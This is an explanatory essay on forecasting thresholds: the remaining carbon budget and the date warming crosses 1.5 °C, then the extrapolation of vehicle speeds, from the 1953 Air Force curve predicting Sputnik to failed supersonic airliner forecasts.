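The slope of the line is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts it at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. At present emissions of about 42 Gt a year, CO2 adds roughly 0.019 °C of warming each year. A straight line also means that any temperature limit corresponds to a fixed total of CO2 emissions, and the part not yet emitted is the remaining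 carbon budget.

### The 2026 calculation

The IPCC publishes its main assessments six to eight years apart. In between, a group of climate scientists updates the key figures every year with the same methods. The latest update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), combines five terms.

| Term | Meaning | Value for 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Human-induced warming so far | average for 2016–2025, without natural variation | 1.24 °C |
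| TCRE | warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2 | 0.45 °C |
| Zero emissions commitment | further warming from past CO2 after emissions stop | 0 °C |
| Future non-CO2 warming | net effect of other gases and of particles in the air | 0.10 °C |
| Other feedbacks | CO2 from thawing permafrost and similar sources | 7 Gt |

The average for a decade best describes its midpoint, so the calculation starts at the turn of 2020 to 2021. The CO2 that people could emit from then on is

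(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10)/0.45 = 0.356 thousand Gt

or about 360 Gt. People emitted 213 Gt between the midpoint and the end of 2025. Subtracting that and the 7 Gt for feedbacks, about 220 Gt in all, leaves roughly 136 Gt. The published figure is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding. At 42 Gt a year, the budget lasts 3.1 years and runs out in early 2029.

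### Why the direct trend gives a later date

Forecasters can also skip the budget and extend the temperature trend itself. Human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so the wait is

(1.50 − 1.37)/0.027 = 4.8 years

Counted from the middle of 2025, that gives the spring of 2030. Forster and colleagues round it to "around the year 2030".

The trend gives the date when human-induced warming reaches 1.5 °C. The budget runs out when people have emitted enough CO2 for a 50% chance that warming will eventually reach 1.5 °C, even if they emit no more. On the present trend, warming in early 2029 would be about 1.47 °C. The budget runs out sooner because the calculation sets aside 0.10 °C for warming from causes other than CO2, and part of that warming will come later.

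Much of it involves aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Burning coal and oil produces sulphur dioxide, which forms these particles, so burning less of both cuts CO2 emissions but also removes some cooling. Aerosols also help explain why total warming is 0.027 °C a year when CO2 accounts for only 0.019 °C.

A government planning when to reach net zero needs the budget. To date the crossing itself, the trend is the better guide.

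### The range around both dates

The 130 Gt figure is the middle of a wide distribution. The table shows the budgets that Forster and colleagues calculate when they allow for uncertainty in TCRE alone, and how long each would last at 42 Gt a year.

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Budget from January 2026 | Time left | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 Gt | 3 months | spring 2026 |
| 83% | 30 Gt | 9 months | autumn 2026 |
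| 67% | 80 Gt | 1.9 years | late 2027 |
| 50% | 130 Gt | 3.1 years | early 2029 |
| 33% | 210 Gt | 5.0 years | end of 2030 |
| 17% | 340 Gt | 8.1 years | early 2034 |
| 10% | 480 Gt | 11.4 years | mid-2037 |

The range of dates extends further on the late side because the carbon budget is the warming room divided by TCRE. With the IPCC's upper value of 0.63, the 0.16 °C of room allows 254 Gt from the midpoint, and subtracting 220 Gt leaves 34 Gt. With the lower value of 0.27, it allows 593 Gt and leaves 373 Gt. The same 220 Gt is subtracted from both totals, so uncertainty about TCRE becomes large compared with the remaining budget as the total shrinks.

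Other gases and aerosols can move the CO2 budget of 130 Gt by about 200 Gt either way, or nearly five years of emissions. The budget could therefore have run out as early as the spring of 2024, or it could last until late 2033. According to Forster's supplement to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the central estimate already assumes that methane emissions fall by 51% between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by 22% and sulphur dioxide by 78%. If countries stop burning fossil fuels but leave methane from farming as it is, the CO2 budget will be smaller than 130 Gt.

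The range is widest when it includes uncertainty about how the temperature will change after emissions stop. Forster's supplement sets this uncertainty at ±0.19 °C and averages two simple climate models. The central budget rises to 190 Gt, but the budgets run from −360 Gt for a 90% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C to 1,000 Gt for a 10% chance. The corresponding dates for exhausting the budget run from 2017 to 2049. A negative budget means past emissions have already committed the world to more than 1.5 °C, and bringing the temperature back down would require removing CO2 from the air.

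The direct trend avoids these terms, but the date it gives is much more sensitive to uncertainty about the level of warming than about the rate, because the level is already close to 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues give likely ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 °C per decade for the rate and 1.1 to 1.7 °C for the level in 2025. Varying only the rate puts the crossing between late 2028 and the start of 2032, while varying only the level puts it between about 2018 and 2040.

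The warming level comes from three statistical methods that separate human influence from natural variation in different ways. Two of them put warming in 2025 at 1.33 °C, with rates of 0.26 and 0.27 °C per decade, and each implies that warming will reach 1.5 °C around the start of 2032. The third, regularised optimal fingerprinting, gives 1.44 °C and 0.39 °C per decade, which implies early 2027. The published level averages all three methods, but the published rate is based on the two lower rates because natural variability strongly affects the fingerprinting result. Using only those two methods for the level as well would move the central date about a year and a half later.

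### From the Fifth Assessment to the Sixth

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013–2014 gave a CO2 budget from 2011 of 550 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and 400 Gt for a two-thirds chance. At 42 Gt a year, the first would run out in early 2024 and the second in mid-2020. The IPCC derived these budgets from complex climate models, using the cumulative CO2 emissions at the point when each simulation passed 1.5 °C. The budget for an even chance did run out as calculated, but human-induced warming in 2024 was only about 1.36 °C. If the date given by the present trend is right, the 2024 date was about six years too early.

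Richard Millar and colleagues identified the problem in September 2017. At the cumulative emissions the world had reached by 2015, the models simulated about 0.3 °C more warming than scientists had observed. Millar's team started instead from the observed warming, which they put at 0.93 °C in 2015, and calculated how much more CO2 could be emitted before the world warmed another 0.6 °C. For a two-thirds chance of staying within that limit, they found a budget of about 730 Gt after 2015, or 880 Gt with strong cuts in other gases. Deducting five years of emissions from the IPCC's 400 Gt would have left only about 200 Gt.

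Some newspapers presented the result as proof that climate models exaggerated warming. Millar and his co-author Myles Allen disagreed, because the models had reproduced temperature over time fairly well and the mismatch was between temperature and cumulative emissions. Other climate scientists objected to the paper's starting level of warming. Millar's team had used a temperature record with poor coverage of the Arctic, which warms fastest. Other records showed more warming, and if they were right, less further warming remained before 1.5 °C.

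Later data suggest that the budget at the start of 2016 should have been roughly 500 Gt, since people emitted about 415 Gt from 2016 to 2025 and the current budget for a two-thirds chance is 80 Gt. By that measure, Millar's lower figure was about 235 Gt too high and the older one about 295 Gt too low. The critics were right about the temperature record. The current estimate for 2010–2019, a decade centred on the start of 2015, is 1.07 °C. That is 0.14 °C above Millar's level, a difference equivalent to about 310 Gt, which is more than enough to explain why Millar's figure was too high.

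In its special report on 1.5 °C, published in October 2018, the IPCC adopted the idea of starting from observed warming. Its budget for an even chance was 580 Gt from the start of 2018, roughly 300 Gt more than the Fifth Assessment implied for the same date. The report also projected that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It assessed human-induced warming at 1.0 °C in 2017, rising by 0.2 °C per decade. Those rounded figures give a date of about 2042, while the IPCC's own central date was around 2040.

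At 42 Gt a year, 580 Gt runs out in late 2031, so a single report contained two very different dates. Part of the gap came from how temperature was measured. The 580 Gt budget used air temperature everywhere, whereas most historical records use water temperature over the oceans, which has risen less. On that measure, the budget was 770 Gt and would last until 2036.

Revised data closed much of the remaining gap. Forster and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2017 with current methods and found 1.12 °C of warming instead of 1.0 °C. With the rate kept at 0.2 °C per decade, the higher level moves the trend date from about 2042 to 2036. Their recalculated rate for 2010–2019, 0.26 °C per decade, moves it to about 2032. These changes correct earlier underestimates of both the level and the rate of warming, and do not mean that the world warmed faster in the intervening months than the 2018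 report expected.

The Sixth Assessment in 2021 made most of this correction. It moved the central estimate of the crossing date to the early 2030s, about ten years before the middle of the 2018 range, and attributed roughly half of the shift to higher estimates of past warming. The budget hardly changed. It was 500 Gt from the start of 2020, almost exactly the 2018 figure of 580 Gt minus two years of emissions.

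### The yearly updates and the unchanged 130

The table converts each central budget into a date by assuming constant emissions of 42 Gt a year. The dates differ slightly from those in the original publications, which used the annual emissions of their time.

| Estimate | Counted from | Even-chance budget | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment (2014) | 2011 | 550 Gt | early 2024 |
| Special report (2018) | 2018 | 580 Gt | late 2031 |
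| Sixth Assessment (2021) | 2020 | 500 Gt | late 2031 |
| Yearly update, 2023 | 2023 | 250 Gt | end of 2028 |
| Yearly update, 2024 | 2024 | 200 Gt | late 2028 |
| Yearly update, 2025 | 2025 | 130 Gt | early 2028 |
| Yearly update, 2026 | 2026 | 130 Gt | early 2029 |

If scientists only subtracted emissions from a fixed total, the last column would hardly change. The 370 Gt fall from the Sixth Assessment to the 2026 update therefore has two parts. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 Gt to CO2 that people emitted from 2020 to 2025. The other 120 Gt or so, nearly three years at current emissions, comes from re-estimation. Better models of aerosols removed about 100 Gt, because they showed that cleaner air would unmask more warming. A newer set of emission scenarios removed about 10 Gt, and higher recent warming a few tens more. (The parts are rounded and add up to slightly more than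 the total.)

The 2023 update already included most of the re-estimation. That is why the exhaustion date moved three years earlier between 2021 and 2023, although emissions in those years were close to normal.

The estimated remaining budget was 130 Gt in both 2025 and 2026, even though 42 Gt was emitted in 2025. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-induced warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset those emissions. Consistent with this, the single-year estimates rose from 1.36 °C to 1.37 °C, 0.017 °C less than the 0.027 °C rise the trend implied. That shortfall is equivalent to 38 Gt. Forster and colleagues attribute part of it to a new version of HadCRUT5, a major temperature record, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

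This can't be the whole explanation, because the budget uses the ten-year average rather than the single-year value. Each update starts from the midpoint of a new decade and subtracts the five years of emissions since. If nothing else changes, the budget falls by the increase in the average divided by TCRE. The average rose from 1.22 °C in the 2025 update to 1.24 °C in 2026, which should have cut the budget by about 44 Gt. Rounding in the published figures could hide about 30 Gt of that. The rest must come from small changes in other inputs, such as the allowance for non-CO2 warming.

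The previous update had erred in the opposite direction, with the budget falling by 70 Gt between 2024 and 2025, much more than people had emitted. Over the two years, the budget also fell by 70 Gt, while emissions totalled about 84 Gt. The change between consecutive updates is therefore a poor measure of progress, because re-estimation can shift the budget by as much as a full year of emissions.

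### The Global Carbon Project's figure

The Global Carbon Project published a larger budget in November 2026. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the budget at 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions. The previous edition gave 170 Gt from the start of 2026 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The Forster group's estimate from the same date was 130 Gt.

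The two figures are not fully independent. In earlier editions, the Global Carbon Project averaged the Sixth Assessment's budget with the latest yearly update's, after subtracting the emissions since each budget's start date. The same method gives close to the published 150 Gt if the new budget starts in January 2027. Subtracting about 250 Gt for 2020 to 2025 and 43 Gt for 2026 from the Sixth Assessment's 500 Gt leaves 207 Gt. Subtracting the 43 Gt for 2026 from the yearly update's 130 Gt leaves 87 Gt, and the average of the two is 147 Gt.

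On that reading, the budget would last until mid-2030 at current emissions, over a year longer than the Forster group's budget. The extra time comes from giving half the weight to a 2021 estimate that does not include the newer aerosol models. The Forster group's lower figure is the better guide unless those models are wrong.

Both groups convert a budget into years by assuming constant emissions, and this is the least uncertain step. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. In 2026 a war with Iran closed the strait of Hormuz and cut oil emissions by a projected 1.9%. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement fell by about 0.4%, but fires and forest damage in south-east Asia raised total CO2 emissions from 42.8 to 43.3 Gt. Using 43.3 instead of 42 Gt a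 year brings forward the end of the 130 Gt budget by about five weeks.

Scientists publish carbon budgets partly in the hope that governments will act and prove the forecast date wrong, which would make the forecast self-defeating. The slower growth in emissions is consistent with such an effect, but cheaper solar panels and batteries would also explain it. Only a steep fall in emissions would change the date much. If emissions fell in a straight line, reaching zero just as the budget ran out, a budget B would last 2B/E years, where E is the starting annual rate. For 130 Gt that is about six years, twice as long as at constant emissions.

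### What counts as crossing

A single year has already passed 1.5 °C. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing on the Forster group's results, puts 2024 at 1.52 °C above pre-industrial levels. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, raised the temperature that year. The figure for 2025, when natural swings contributed little, was 1.39 °C. The briefing forecasts another year above 1.5 °C within the next four years.

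The Paris Agreement does not define how to measure when the world crosses 1.5 °C, but scientists generally read the limit as referring to long-term warming. In the Sixth Assessment and Forster's supplement, the world reaches 1.5 °C when average warming over 20 years exceeds that level. The IPCC dates the crossing to the middle of the 20-year period. Averaging removes most natural variation but delays the answer by a decade, because a 20-year average centred on 2030 will not be complete until 2040.

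In 2023, Richard Betts and colleagues proposed a way round the delay. They averaged observations from the past ten years with forecasts for the next ten, to get a 20-year mean centred on the present. For 2022 their method gave 1.26 °C, the same as the Forster group's estimate of human-induced warming. Because half of the period is forecast, a sudden change in emissions or a large volcanic eruption could later move the date. The IPCC's 2018 definition has the same weakness, since it uses a 30-year average centred on the current year and assumes that the trend will continue.

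Two studies from 2025 looked for early evidence of the 1.5 °C crossing in the heat of 2023 and 2024. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues examined warming levels that the world had already crossed, such as 0.8 and 1.0 °C. The first year above each level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it, and climate models mostly showed the same pattern for 1.5 °C unless countries cut emissions very rapidly. If 2024 follows this pattern, the crossing date is no later than the end of 2033. This result is consistent with a date around 2030 but can't narrow the estimate much.

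Alex Cannon reached the stronger conclusion that the long-term average may already have passed 1.5 °C. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above that level, and in the model simulations he examined, the long-term average had usually crossed the threshold well before such a run.

The temperature in 2025 is evidence against long-term warming having already exceeded 1.5 °C by mid-2024. If it had, a year with little natural warming or cooling should have been at least that hot, but 2025 was more than 0.1 °C below 1.5 °C and within 0.02 °C of the estimate of human-induced warming. A weak La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, may have lowered the temperature slightly, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The long run of hot months more likely reflects an unusually large natural swing.

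By November 2026, warming had not crossed 1.5 °C under any long-term definition, so these forecasts cannot yet be given a final score. The 2018 range of 2030 to 2052 may still prove correct, although its earliest date is now the central estimate.

### How accurate past projections were

Climate scientists have projected temperatures since the 1970s, so their projections can be checked against several decades of observations. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared the rate of warming in 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the rate later observed. Ten of the 17 were statistically indistinguishable from observations.

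A temperature projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the assumed emissions are wrong. Hausfather's team separated these errors by dividing each projected temperature change by the change in forcing, the extra energy that gases and particles trap. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected too much warming mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, which countries soon began to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. For a given amount of forcing, his model projected close to the observed warming.

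That is good evidence for the physics but weaker evidence for dates, because a date depends on both parts being right. For example, the IPCC's first report projected in 1990 that, under business as usual, the world would warm by 0.3 °C per decade and be about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation by 2025. The actual figure was 1.39 °C. Under the 1990 projection, the world would have reached 1.5 °C in the 2000s.

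Agreement with observations within statistical error is also a loose test of how well a projection can date a threshold. Natural variation over a few decades could easily hide a 20% overestimate of the warming rate, and a crossing expected in 30 years would then come six years late. Present estimates are less exposed to this error mainly because only 0.13 °C of warming is left to forecast, rather than because models have improved.

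### Whether warming has accelerated

Scientists agree that the planet has warmed faster since 2000 than in the late twentieth century as a whole, but they dispute whether the pace has increased again in the past decade, and by how much. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues found in 2024 that the temperature record up to 2023 did not show a statistically detectable surge beyond the warming trend that began in the 1970s. Natural variation was so large that they could have detected only a very strong acceleration. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf then removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun. In their adjusted data, warming after 2015 was significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

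The findings are compatible, because reducing the noise makes a smaller change visible. But the second result depends on how well the authors removed natural variation, especially in 2023 and 2024.

Nearly all of the apparent acceleration in the IPCC-style figures, from 0.2 °C per decade in the Sixth Assessment to 0.27 °C in 2026, comes from re-estimation. Forster and colleagues find 0.26 °C per decade when they recalculate the earlier period, 2010–2019, with current data and methods. The observed trend, which includes natural variation, fell from 0.37 to 0.30 °C per decade between the same periods. Forster's group does find an acceleration since the 2000s and attributes it mainly to falling aerosol pollution. They also see a very slight slowdown in human-induced warming over the last three years, because aerosol emissions are no longer falling as quickly.

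James Hansen and others argue that the IPCC underestimates both the cooling effect of aerosols and the climate's sensitivity to CO2, and that cleaner air will therefore bring faster warming than the central estimates imply. Michael Mann and other critics reply that observed warming remains within the range of standard model projections. Hansen has some support from the rise in the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy the planet absorbs minus the energy it radiates to space. The imbalance averaged 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–2018 and 1.12 in 2013–2025. Forster and colleagues call this increase higher than expected and list observational error, underestimated aerosol effects, changes in clouds and higher climate sensitivity as possible causes. The evidence does not yet distinguish between them.

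The dispute over the warming rate changes the date of 1.5 °C by only a few years. Starting from 1.37 °C in 2025, warming of 0.2 °C per decade would reach 1.5 °C at the start of 2032, and 0.4 °C per decade would reach it in late 2028. The same rates would reach 2 °C in about 2057 and 2041.

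## Aircraft speed records and the first satellite

Climate scientists can explain why warming follows cumulative emissions, but forecasters who extrapolated vehicle speeds had no such theory, only a list of records set by horses, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. By one account, US Air Force officers nevertheless used such a list in 1953 to predict the launch of the first satellite almost to the month.

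### The 1953 speed curve

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, gives this account in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He says that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time. His own version of the curve starts with a runner at 10 mph and a horse at 30 mph. Train speeds rise from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and aeroplane speeds rise from 30 mph in 1903 to Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947 and Mach 2 about five years later. According to Stine, the Air Force group predicted from its curve that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards.

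The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The official announcement, reprinted in Air Force Magazine (2007), gave the satellite's orbital velocity as about 8,000 metres per second, or 17,900 mph. The Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959. Both predictions were very good, if the officers really made them in 1953.

The evidence for that is weak. Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik, and he doesn't reproduce the chart or name the officers who drew it. An editor's note describes Stine as a close associate of William Davis, a former head of the research office, who may have told him the story. The note also says that around the start of 1958 Stine himself expected a man in orbit in 1967, so if he knew about the curve then, he did not rely on it. By 1961 he was writing that this should happen that year, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April.

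The office took space flight seriously before Sputnik. At its first astronautics symposium, in February 1957, the general in charge of the Air Force's missile programme presented the long-range missile as a step towards space (Schriever, 1957, *ICBM*). This makes Stine's story more plausible, but only a chart from 1953, or a mention of its date printed before October 1957, could confirm it.

### Whether a curve could have given 1957

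Simple extrapolation of the speeds known in 1953 gives much later dates. The table shows three attempts. The third uses a curve that goes to infinity in 1982, the year Stine later chose:

v = A/(1982 − t)^a

Here v is speed, t is the year, and A and a are constants. Fitting the curve to the first aeroplane and the first supersonic flight gives an exponent a of about 3.8.

| Speeds used | Type of curve | Date for orbital velocity |
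|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, 1903 to 1953 | exponential, doubling every 9.2 years | 1988 |
| Large rockets, 1942 to 1949 | exponential, doubling every 10 to 11 years | late 1960s |
| Aeroplanes, 1903 to 1947 | infinite in 1982 | 1967 |

The top speed had to double about once a year to get from Mach 2 in November 1953 to orbital velocity in October 1957. A hand-drawn curve can bend upwards that sharply, particularly if it switches from aeroplanes to rockets at the right moment, but it is easier to draw for someone who already knows when the first satellite was launched.

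Rocket programmes explain the date better, although most of the decisions came after 1953. Scientists advising the US Defense Department had concluded in 1948 that a satellite was technically feasible but not worth the cost. Researchers had also chosen 1957–1958 for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements, because they expected many sunspots then. That choice may have suggested a date to anyone guessing in 1953. *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of documents on the US space programme, describes discussions among Lloyd Berkner and ten colleagues in October 1954, the month the Geophysical Year's organisers called on governments to try to launch satellites.

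The Soviet government had approved the R-7 missile that May, and it first flew its full range in August 1957. Its designers meant to launch a large scientific satellite, but the satellite was late, so they launched a much simpler one. The US Army could probably have been first. In September 1956 it flew a rocket with ballast in its top stage instead of the motor that could have put that stage into orbit. A curve drawn in 1953 could not have included these choices, any of which could have moved the date by a year.

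Two timetables in *Look* magazine show how much it helps forecasters to know about actual programmes. At the start of 1958, the magazine pooled expert opinion and put the first manned satellite between 1970 and 1980. Two years later, after both superpowers had begun work on manned flight, it correctly predicted men in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

Stine says that the officers drew their curve to persuade the Air Force to start work on space flight. If an American rocket had met the predicted date, the forecast might have been self-fulfilling, but the rocket that met it was Soviet, so persuasion within the US Air Force can't explain the match.

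### Envelope curves and infinite speed

Stine also explained that the speed curve kept rising because new types of vehicle took over from old ones. Each type improves quickly at first, then levels off as it approaches its practical limit. The curve along the tops of these S-shaped histories, called an envelope curve, can keep rising even though each type levels off.

The shape of the envelope depends on how often new types arrive. Suppose each one raises the speed limit by the same factor. If they arrive at equal intervals, the envelope grows exponentially. But suppose the first interval is T and each interval is q times the one before, where q is less than 1. The intervals then add up to

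T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q)

which is a finite time. An endless series of new vehicles would arrive before that date, and speed would become infinite.

Stine's examples fit this pattern. He dates trains from 1830 and aeroplanes from 1903, 73 years later. The German V-2, the first large ballistic rocket, first flew successfully in 1942, 39 years after the aeroplane. The second gap is 0.53 times the first. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, a successor to the rocket would have arrived in about 1963, and speed would have become infinite in about 1987.

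Stine plotted the data on several logarithmic scales, found that the curve still bent upwards, and projected that manned vehicles would reach near-infinite speed in 1982. He had no idea how anyone would achieve this, but he expected a breakthrough within a few years. From other curves, he projected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

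No successor to the rocket appeared. Apollo 10's crew reached 24,791 mph in May 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since. *Speculative Extrapolation* (2024) estimates that top vehicle speed rose about three hundredfold between 1900 and 1960. Another such increase from Sputnik's 8 km per second would have given 2,400 km per second by 2020. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 192 km per second in 2024, largely by falling towards the Sun.

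Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, calls Stine's trends "idle curves" that join several quite different histories. He also points out that no material object can travel faster than light, so near-infinite speed was never possible. Broderick (1996), in *Naive extrapolation*, recalls that when the two men corresponded in the 1990s, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

An envelope curve can still correct the common mistake of treating the limit of the present technology as the limit for all technologies. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) notes that early investigators wrongly took the speed of sound as the upper limit for aircraft. An envelope drawn through the speeds of trains and propeller aircraft would have suggested that higher speeds were possible. But extending the curve means assuming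 that another technology will always be available, and in 1961 only the past record supported that assumption.

### Military aircraft as a lead indicator

For about fifty years, the speeds of the fastest military and civil aircraft doubled roughly every decade. Ralph Lenz, who worked on development planning for the Air Force, described a way to use the relationship between the two in his 1962 report *Technological Forecasting*. Air forces adopted faster aircraft before airlines did, so military speeds could serve as a lead indicator for transports. The forecaster plots both series and measures how many years transports lag behind at a given speed:

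date for transports = date for military aircraft + lag

Once a fighter has reached the threshold, the forecaster only needs to estimate the lag, without extending the military trend. But forecasters can't use this method to predict far ahead, because it works only for speeds that military aircraft have already reached.

The link existed because governments paid to develop engines and airframes that civil manufacturers could adapt. DoD-NASA-DoT's *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* later reviewed how military research had helped civil aviation since 1925. The table applies Lenz's method to three speeds. The airliner speeds and dates come from the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980), a study for Congress.

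| Speed | Fighter in service | Airliner in service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mph | Hawker Hurricane, 1937 | Douglas DC-6, 1948 | 11 years |
| 525 mph | Messerschmitt Me 262, 1944 | Boeing 707, 1958 | 14 years |
| Mach 2 | Lockheed F-104, 1958 | Concorde, 1976 | 18 years |

A forecaster who kept the 14-year lag would have expected a Mach 2 airliner in 1972. One who noticed that the lag was growing would have allowed 17 years and expected it in 1975, within about a year of the actual date. (The lags are approximate, because the table compares a fighter's top speed with an airliner's cruising speed.)

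The airliner trend alone predicts Concorde's date equally well. Cruising speeds rose from 115 mph for the Ford Tri-Motor of 1926 to 525 mph for the 707, doubling every 14.6 years. Concorde's 1,300 mph required another 1.3 doublings, or 19 years at that rate, which gives 1977.

Both methods fail for the next step. The SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft that cruised above Mach 3, entered service in 1966, so a lag of 18 to 21 years would have put a Mach 3 airliner in the mid-1980s, but nobody built one. Fighters also stopped getting faster, which gave users of Lenz's method some warning. The F-35, which entered service in 2015, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6.

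### The supersonic fleets that airlines never bought

In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, a Boeing paper from about 1960, Goodmanson and Romberg expected long-range flying to be supersonic within ten years. They based the date on finance as well as on the state of the technology. Airlines were writing off their first jets over ten years, so they would be able to afford replacements around 1970. Goodmanson and Romberg expected the world to need about 450 supersonic aircraft by 1975.

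Later forecasts were higher. Flight International reports that in 1967 the International Air Transport Association expected a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was building Concorde with its French partner, estimated it would sell at least 250. Boeing staff and airlines thought the 747 might have a short career as a passenger aircraft, so Boeing put the flight deck above the main deck to allow freight loading through the nose.

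In December 1968, the Soviet Tu-144 became the first supersonic airliner to fly, and Concorde followed in March 1969. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde carried paying passengers from January 1976 to October 2003, but the Tu-144 did so for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Only 20 Concordes were built, including four for development, compared with more than 1,500 Boeing 747s. Fourteen Concordes went into airline service, all with British Airways and Air France.

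In this record, forecasters dated one threshold fairly well, but a forecast of adoption failed completely. Hetman (1977), in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, reproduces a scale with separate levels for a full-scale prototype, first commercial use and wide adoption. Supersonic airliners reached the prototype level in 1968 and first commercial use in the mid-1970s, but were never widely adopted.

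Reaching the physical threshold also required fewer parties to agree than wide adoption did. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to develop Concorde and paid for it from public funds, so two governments were enough to make supersonic passenger flight happen. Wide adoption depended on airlines expecting to make money.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Jet airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 600 mph for a long version of the DC-8 introduced in 1967 and 575 mph for the 747 of 1970. The newest long-range airliners, the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, cruise at about Mach 0.85, or 560 mph. Processor clock speeds also levelled off after 2004. Heat was the main obstacle for processors, whereas several costs rise together when airliners fly faster.

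The first is drag, which rises steeply as an aircraft approaches Mach 1. Air flowing over parts of the wing exceeds the speed of sound and forms shock waves, which take energy from the aircraft. Designers can limit the extra drag with a thin, short wing and a slender body, but such a wing is inefficient at low speeds and such a body has less room for passengers.

Its effect on fuel use follows from a standard formula for the distance an aircraft can cruise:

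range = (V/c)·(L/D)·ln(W0/W1)

V is speed, and c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W0 and W1 are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. Concorde flew 2.3 times as fast as a 747, but its L/D was about 7, compared with about 17 for the 747, so these two differences nearly cancel. Concorde's engines also burned almost twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, so it flew only about half as far when burning the same share of its weight as fuel.

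Air heats up when a fast aircraft compresses it. At cruising altitude the outside air is at about −56 °C, or 217 kelvins, and the temperature where it comes to rest against the nose is

T = 217·(1 + 0.2·M²)

where M is the Mach number. This gives −25 °C at Mach 0.85, 117 °C at Mach 2 and 333 °C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose strength during long exposure to temperatures much above Concorde's, so a faster airliner needs steel or titanium. Goodmanson and Romberg put the change slightly above Mach 2 and expected fuel tanks at Mach 3 to need protection against spontaneous ignition.

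Extra speed also saves less and less time. A 3,500-mile flight takes seven hours at 500 mph, 2.7 hours at 1,300 mph and 1.75 hours at 2,000 mph, before adding time for climbing and descending. Going from a subsonic jet to Mach 2 saves more than four hours, but going from Mach 2 to Mach 3 saves less than one. Airlines may not be able to use that extra time either, because an aircraft earns more only if it can fit in another trip between acceptable departure and arrival times.

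Shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom, which follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route. Goodmanson and Romberg expected the boom from a large airliner to be objectionable even when the aircraft flew at 70,000 feet, and to break some windows. They concluded that supersonic flights across the United States were extremely doubtful. The US government banned such flights by civil aircraft in 1973, and several other countries also restricted supersonic flight over land.

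The ban cannot explain why Boeing's forecast failed, because Goodmanson and Romberg had already excluded routes where the boom would be a serious problem. Their larger error was expecting operating costs to fall as speed increased up to about Mach 2. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1970 estimate that a supersonic airliner would cost about 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an equivalent subsonic one. It could carry about twice as many passengers per day for its size, but its total operating costs would still be 35 to 45% higher.

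Higher fuel prices widened the gap. A faster aircraft and its crew can produce more seat-miles per hour, but speed does not reduce the fuel needed for each seat-mile. Goodmanson and Romberg had estimated that fuel would make up about half of a supersonic airliner's direct operating cost. At that share, doubling the fuel price would raise the direct operating cost by about 50%. Crude oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–1974, two years before Concorde entered service.

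Higher fares then reduced the number of aircraft that manufacturers could sell, which raised the cost of each one. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrates this with a hypothetical market for 100 supersonic aircraft at fares 1.5 times the subsonic level. If better technology cut fares by 10%, demand would grow to about 175 aircraft, and the savings from building more aircraft would bring the total fare reduction to 17%. Higher costs have the opposite effect, so a modest underestimate of costs can turn a forecast of hundreds of aircraft into sales of 14.

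### Choosing the trend and the model

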